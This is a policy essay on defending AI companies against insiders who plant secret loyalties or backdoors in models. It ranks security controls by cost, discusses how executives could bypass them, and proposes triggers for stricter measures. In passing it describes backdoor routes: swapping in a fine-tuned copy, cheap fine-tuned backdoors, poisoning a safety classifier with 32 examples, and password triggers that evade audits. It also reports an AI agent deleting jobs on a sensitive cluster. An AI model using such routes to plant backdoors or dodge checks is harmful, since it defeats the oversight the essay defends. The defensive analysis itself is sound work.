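A company that doesn't adopt a control now can still commit to adopting it under specified conditions. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter, policy director at the evaluation group METR, explains how AI companies make such commitments. In an if-then commitment, the company names a dangerous capability and the protections it will need if a model acquires it. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company would need strong assurance that the model would refuse and that nobody could steal its weights. If the protections aren't ready, the company stops advancing the model until they are.

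People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on such a commitment, because sceptics of rapid progress lose little by it if they turn out to be right. Painter has also seen it lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, since managers realise that missing protections could delay a new model.

Companies may break their commitments under pressure. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pushed to cross their own red lines because a rival had crossed the same ones. Small companies have a different problem. One person told Painter that a firm of 30 might have to stop its research and move everyone to security.

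The Security Level 5 Task Force is trying to make it possible to activate the strictest protections late. RAND defined five levels of security for AI companies, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable governments. The task force wants American AI companies to be able to activate this level within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft standard by task force members Thiergart and colleagues gives a timeline of six months, with the goal that companies have this option by 2028 or 2029. The standard includes networks cut off from the outside world, graduated staff vetting, and two-person approval for critical operations involving the most sensitive models.

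No company has yet shown that it can meet the target of activating its protections within three to six months, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can be good enough without government help. Even meeting that target may be too slow. If AI research ran at nine times its recent pace, as Davidson thinks it might, a company would make as much progress in that time as it would in 27 to 54 months at the recent pace. The institute thinks it likely that, by default, companies will automate AI research before they reach SL5. The trigger would therefore have to come well before research speeds up.

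A company could prepare by recording every change to a model's training now and building software that can block unapproved changes, but setting it only to issue warnings. The company could then switch to blocking within days. This gives up some deterrence in the meantime, but the company can learn how many legitimate changes the software would have delayed.

### Whether a demonstrated case could be the trigger

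A demonstrated case would be a poor sole trigger for adopting controls such as logging, because a company might never be able to prove tampering without the evidence that logs provide.

People would also argue about whether a case had been demonstrated. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model, apparently Grok 4, whose habit of consulting Musk's views probably had an innocent explanation. A company that didn't want to pay for stricter controls could claim an innocent explanation for nearly any real case, at least until an investigation finished.

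News of a case also might not reach the companies that need it. Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies share information about threats. Then tampering at one company could lead to stricter controls at the others, even if the affected company wanted to avoid publicity.

Painter suggests that companies may come to need triggers other than capability tests, such as incident reports, because it is getting harder to write tests that models fail. For goal tampering, these reports could include attempts that a control blocked, unexplained edits to production data, and running weights that don't match the approved ones. Such incidents would be easier to prove than a secret loyalty, and a company could discover them before anyone deployed a tampered model. It could activate its expensive controls after a serious incident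 of this kind or once its models reached an agreed level of research ability, whichever came first. A proven case elsewhere should also be enough, but the company shouldn't require one.

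## Which controls are cheap enough to adopt now, and which can wait?

A large AI company can afford five controls now: fingerprints of finished weights, lists of training data kept with key checkpoints, tamper-evident logs, two-person approval for production changes, and a check that the running model is the approved one. It can start small with three others: logging all fine-tuning, outside audits with access to training data, and full data provenance. Separating teams, re-running parts of training, and hardware enforcement can wait until specific warning signs appear. A chief executive could get around most of the cheap controls, but giving outsiders a small role would make this harder at little cost.

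### The ranking

The table lists the controls roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Starred entries are based on published evidence, such as a measurement or a company's experience, and the rest are judgements.

| Control | Set-up cost | Continuing friction | Use without an attacker | Time to build | Strength against a senior executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weight fingerprints | Very low | Almost none | Low | Days | Weak |
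| 2. Data lists and key checkpoints | Low | Almost none | High* | Weeks | Weak |
| 3. Tamper-evident logs | Low | Almost none | Little more than ordinary logs* | Months | Moderate if an outsider holds the latest hash |
| 4. Two-person approval for production changes | Moderate | 0.25% to 1% of staff time* | Low* | Months | Weak |
| 5. Check on the running model | Moderate | Low | Some* | Six months for a prototype* | Moderate |
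| 6. Logging of all fine-tuning | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Months | Moderate |
| 7. Outside audits with training data | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate* | Months | Strong if auditors don't answer to the executive |
| 8. Full data provenance | High | Moderate | High | A year or more | Moderate |
| 9. Keeping teams apart | Low | High* | Negative | Months | Weak |
| 10. Re-running parts of training | High | As much extra computing as the share re-run* | Moderate | Unknown, needs research* | Strong if outsiders do it |
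| 11. Hardware enforcement | Very high | Moderate | Low | Years* | Fairly strong |

Only 11 of the 55 entries have a star, none of them in the last column. The order within each group could easily be wrong, but the division between the groups is more reliable because hashing a file costs far less than designing a chip.

The first five controls would probably fit within the $20 million a year used in the break-even example. At the hypothetical company of 300 people, reviewing one change in ten would cost up to $3 million a year, and the storage estimated earlier would cost about $340,000. The rest would pay for about 16 engineers at $1 million each. RAND includes unalterable log backups in its baseline controls, which suggests that such backups aren't unusual.

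Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025), likewise thinks that these kinds of security controls need little new research. The main obstacle is getting companies to implement them, which Banerjee calls a medium-hard engineering problem with a noticeable loss of productivity. Better data filters and model audits still need a lot of research.

### Which gap to close first

In the January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson describes three situations an AI company could be in. In the weakest, it only audits its finished models. In the next, it also prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or a different prompt. In the strongest, it does both and tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way.

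If a company relies only on audits, an attacker inside it can swap in a privately fine-tuned copy of the model instead of poisoning the main training run. Better audits can't help, because the auditors examined a different model. Davidson would devote only about 5% of research effort to this threat, since the solution is ordinary security work.

Banerjee estimates that training a simple backdoor into a model with 10 million tokens would cost an attacker about $30 at the price OpenAI charged for fine-tuning GPT-4.1. A sophisticated loyalty might need a hundred times as much data or more, which would still cost only a few thousand dollars. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the altered model into service, so the check on the running model deserves priority even though it is probably the hardest of the first five to build.

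If a company prevents swaps, the attacker has to instill the loyalty through the real training process and get it past the audit. Davidson still expects this protection to be inadequate in the long run, because an attacker could choose any password as the trigger and the auditors wouldn't have a complete record of the data to search. Tracking all the data gives the defenders a strong advantage, though an attacker with access to a half-trained model might still create harmless-looking data that plants the loyalty.

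A fingerprint check also can't stop an attacker who gets the altered model approved. Banerjee thinks the easiest route may be to make the disloyal model better at something useful, then persuade colleagues to release it. Banerjee suggests requiring sign-off from independent teams and building each main model from several teams' contributions, so that nobody can submit a finished model of their own. Banerjee and Aarne would also have the release log record what tests the model passed and how it is meant to behave, so that later investigators could compare the model with that record.

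Besides checking the weights, a company needs to compare the prompt, filters and logging settings with an approved version. In the eleven-month gap at Anthropic mentioned earlier, contractors used models without the usual filters for biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges, and a weight fingerprint could have matched the whole time.

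A developer also needs a complete list of its models, including those it never releases. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, recommends such an inventory and warns that some internal models may never be evaluated. In February 2026, Anthropic published a list by category that includes internal models that write training data or help score answers for other models. Someone who swapped one of these could alter the next model without touching the current one.

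### What the companies have disclosed

Davidson suspected that frontier companies were in the audit-only situation. This seems roughly right for Anthropic at the time. In February 2026 it already required a second employee to approve access to model weights, which would have made a swap harder, but it was still only planning to develop a way to prove which weights had produced an answer. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, explains that attackers might modify its models after training to serve their own goals, and that reliable verification would significantly reduce this threat.

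Anthropic began that project by April. By October, according to Anthropic, a prototype was running on the systems that serve its models and checking that answers came from a specific set of weights. The digital signatures Anthropic introduced during the project had by then caught one extremely rare, harmless fault. This is a modest benefit, but it shows that the signatures can detect a real discrepancy.

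Anthropic is therefore moving from the audit-only situation towards preventing swaps, though a prototype doesn't establish that every model in use gets checked. The company also hasn't reached the strongest situation. It monitors training data, but it aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027. It wants those records partly to make sure that insiders, outside attackers or AI models haven't manipulated its training.

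Anthropic's published security standard doesn't cover many of the people who could tamper with a model. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the standard's exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders. Its February 2026 report defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. That probably includes most of the people who train the models. The standard therefore offers little reassurance about insiders, though it is mainly about theft, and Anthropic may have other protections against tampering.

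The exclusion was still in place in August. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet defend against such insiders. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about the third of RAND's five security levels, which should stop many insider threats. The two assessments are hard to reconcile unless RAND's level refers to less capable insiders.

The evidence about the other three companies is thinner and doesn't show which situation they are in. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises extra security during development for any model it rates "Critical", even one it never releases. It has given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating for cybersecurity, so the promise should already apply. But according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the framework describes the extra measures vaguely or not at all. They might include a check for swapped weights, or they might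 only make theft harder.

Google normally refuses to run a program that can reach sensitive data unless the program came from reviewed code. Google DeepMind could use a similar check to prevent model swaps. However, Google's published description is about programs, and a model's weights are a data file that an approved program loads, so the program could pass the check while loading the wrong weights.

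xAI promised after the May 2025 incident to publish Grok's prompts and stop employees from changing them without review. This addresses swapped prompts, but the promise didn't cover weights or training data. Any of these companies may do more than it has announced, since there are good security reasons not to describe every defence.

### Starting the middle group on a small scale

A company could start by logging the fine-tuning of models that monitor, filter or write training data for other models, and log other fine-tuning experiments later. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples planted a backdoor in a safety classifier. The classifier became only slightly less robust, so adversarial testing could miss the change. If an insider can disable a monitor with so few examples, the data used to train monitors deserves at least as much attention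 as the main model's data.

Logging also has to cover the people with the most access. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an AI agent had deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's logging didn't cover the employee who started the agent or the agents it created. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, but ai.rud.is notes that the company can't confirm this because it has no record. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all work on sensitive clusters.

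Outside audits can also start small. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. This is only indirect evidence, because the test covered monitoring rather than training data, but three weeks of one expert's time is a small expense for a company spending billions.

An outside audit of training data would need more access than companies usually give. Anthropic has committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access to models and internal information. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this. The commitment doesn't specify whether the evaluators will see training data. A company could begin by letting evaluators inspect the changes made to the training data for one release.

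Full provenance is harder because companies already have huge stores of old data, and much of their new data comes from suppliers. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on how a supplier could prove that nobody altered its data before delivery. Synthetic data is an easier place to start because the company generates it on its own machines, where software can automatically record which model wrote each example.

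### Why the expensive controls can wait

A company can get part of the benefit of separating its teams without keeping secrets between them. Banerjee suggests letting many employees read the written rules that shape a model's behaviour, but letting only the alignment team change them, with approval from several people. This would make it hard to add an openly worded loyalty unnoticed, but it wouldn't expose a hidden code that readers couldn't recognise. Secrecy makes more sense for the data filters.

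Re-running training can't provide an exact check until large runs can be reproduced exactly, so spending on it now would mostly pay for research. That research is worth funding, but a company has little reason to delay its models for it.

Hardware enforcement could eventually make the other controls much harder to bypass. One form is confidential computing, in which a chip seals off data and code even from the machine's administrators. RAND lists a version of it among its baseline controls, but Anthropic was less sure in February 2026. It listed a study of whether confidential computing was feasible throughout model development among several possible projects, then chose two others. Scale may explain the difference, since sealing one application is much easier than sealing a training run spread over thousands of chips.

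A company can also choose which work to stop. After the security incidents of 2026, Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning. Most of it had resumed by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but some high-risk training environments were still waiting for human review. Reserving expensive checks for high-risk work is more practical than imposing them on every experiment.

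### The problem of executives

The most serious objection to this ranking is that the cheap controls mainly restrict junior staff, while the main concern in the coup analysis is a company's leaders. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee is also most concerned about company leaders and state actors. A chief executive could choose a friendly approver, tell the keeper of the approved list to add another model, or exempt a small team from logging.

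*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" rules for access to training, meaning that the system checks every request, including those from executives. This is a good principle, but if the person who runs the system works for the chief executive, the chief executive may be able to have the rules changed.

One remedy is to require approval from someone outside the chain of command, such as a security officer whom only the board can dismiss. DORA's surveys linked outside approval to slower software delivery, so a company should reserve it for a few decisions, such as releasing a new main model, changing the model's written rules, switching off logging, and exempting anyone from the controls. Fifty such decisions a year, at four hours each, would cost about $100,000 in staff time if an employee costs $1 million a year. The delays would probably cost more, but there would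 be few of them.

An outside approver can still fail, because they don't understand the change or because they come to rely on the executives they are supposed to check. The approver also needs to be a person, or at least an AI system that the company doesn't control. In the coup scenario, the leader replaces potential objectors with obedient AI systems, and requiring two approvals provides no protection if the same person controls both approvers.

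A second remedy is for the company to send the latest hash of its log, 64 characters in a common format, to an outside body every day. The hash would reveal none of the company's secrets but would make any later rewriting of old entries detectable. The outside body would also notice if the daily messages stopped. This is probably the best value of these controls, because it costs almost nothing and works even if every administrator obeys the executive.

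The outsider can't tell whether the log was accurate or complete when it was written. An auditor could compare it with records of computer use, since an unlogged training run should show up as chip time the log doesn't explain. This would work best for large runs. A $30 fine-tuning job could easily go unnoticed, though the altered model would still have to get past the check on running models.

The third remedy is board oversight. Under the White House Accord, auditors are supposed to report to an independent board committee. Anthropic also shares its unredacted safety roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of its directors. Wide internal access is useful because many people would already know about a safeguard if an executive abandoned it.

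Boards often depend on executives for information, though, and an executive with enough votes may be able to replace the directors. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as warnings about concentrated power without accountability. Enron had a board and a large outside auditor. A committee that meets four times a year and reads summaries written by management would probably miss a secret loyalty. It would have a better chance if it received alerts directly from the logging system and could hire its own experts.

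Government auditors could help, but they may not be neutral. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* points out that American agencies have good reason to look for models that favour an AI company or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the executive branch itself. All the institutions now able to evaluate frontier models are part of that branch. At least some outside auditors should therefore answer to neither the company nor the president.

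Even with all three remedies in place, a leader who controls the board, the staff and the computers could tamper with a model, but would need more accomplices and have more trouble erasing the evidence. A company whose founder already has that much control should adopt outside audits now rather than later, because its internal approvals offer much less protection.

### What should bring the deferred controls forward

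Every deferred control needs a trigger that people can observe without first proving that a model has a secret loyalty. The choice of triggers is also a judgement, and a company could reasonably choose different ones.

| Deferred control | Event that should bring it forward |
|---|---|
| Logging of all fine-tuning | The company finds a model in use, including a filter or monitor, and can't say who fine-tuned it or on what data |
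| Outside audits with training data | An executive overrides an approval or switches off logging, or a model favours a particular person and staff can't explain why within a month |
| Full data provenance | Staff can't trace a harmful example to its source, or known bad samples get past the filters |
| Keeping teams apart | Someone copies filter code they don't need, or poisoned data appears that someone has clearly tailored to the filters |
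| Re-running parts of training | Researchers make a large training run repeat exactly |
| Hardware enforcement | The company begins to specify new chips or data centres, or an administrator bypasses the software check on running models |

An executive might deny that a trigger had been met. To make that harder, the company could publish the triggers in its Illinois safety framework, which independent auditors will check from 2028, and name someone outside management to decide whether one has been met.

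These triggers may come too late for controls that take a long time to build. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI. A company that waited until then to start building full provenance might lack it for the first year of automated research. Companies should therefore begin designing the system now, even if they don't yet apply it to all their data.

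The hardware decision may be even more urgent, because Anthropic is increasing construction of its own data centres and many hardware features are hard to add later. In October, the company added goals for the physical and platform security of those sites. It can postpone buying the full system, but it should decide now which features it would regret leaving out.
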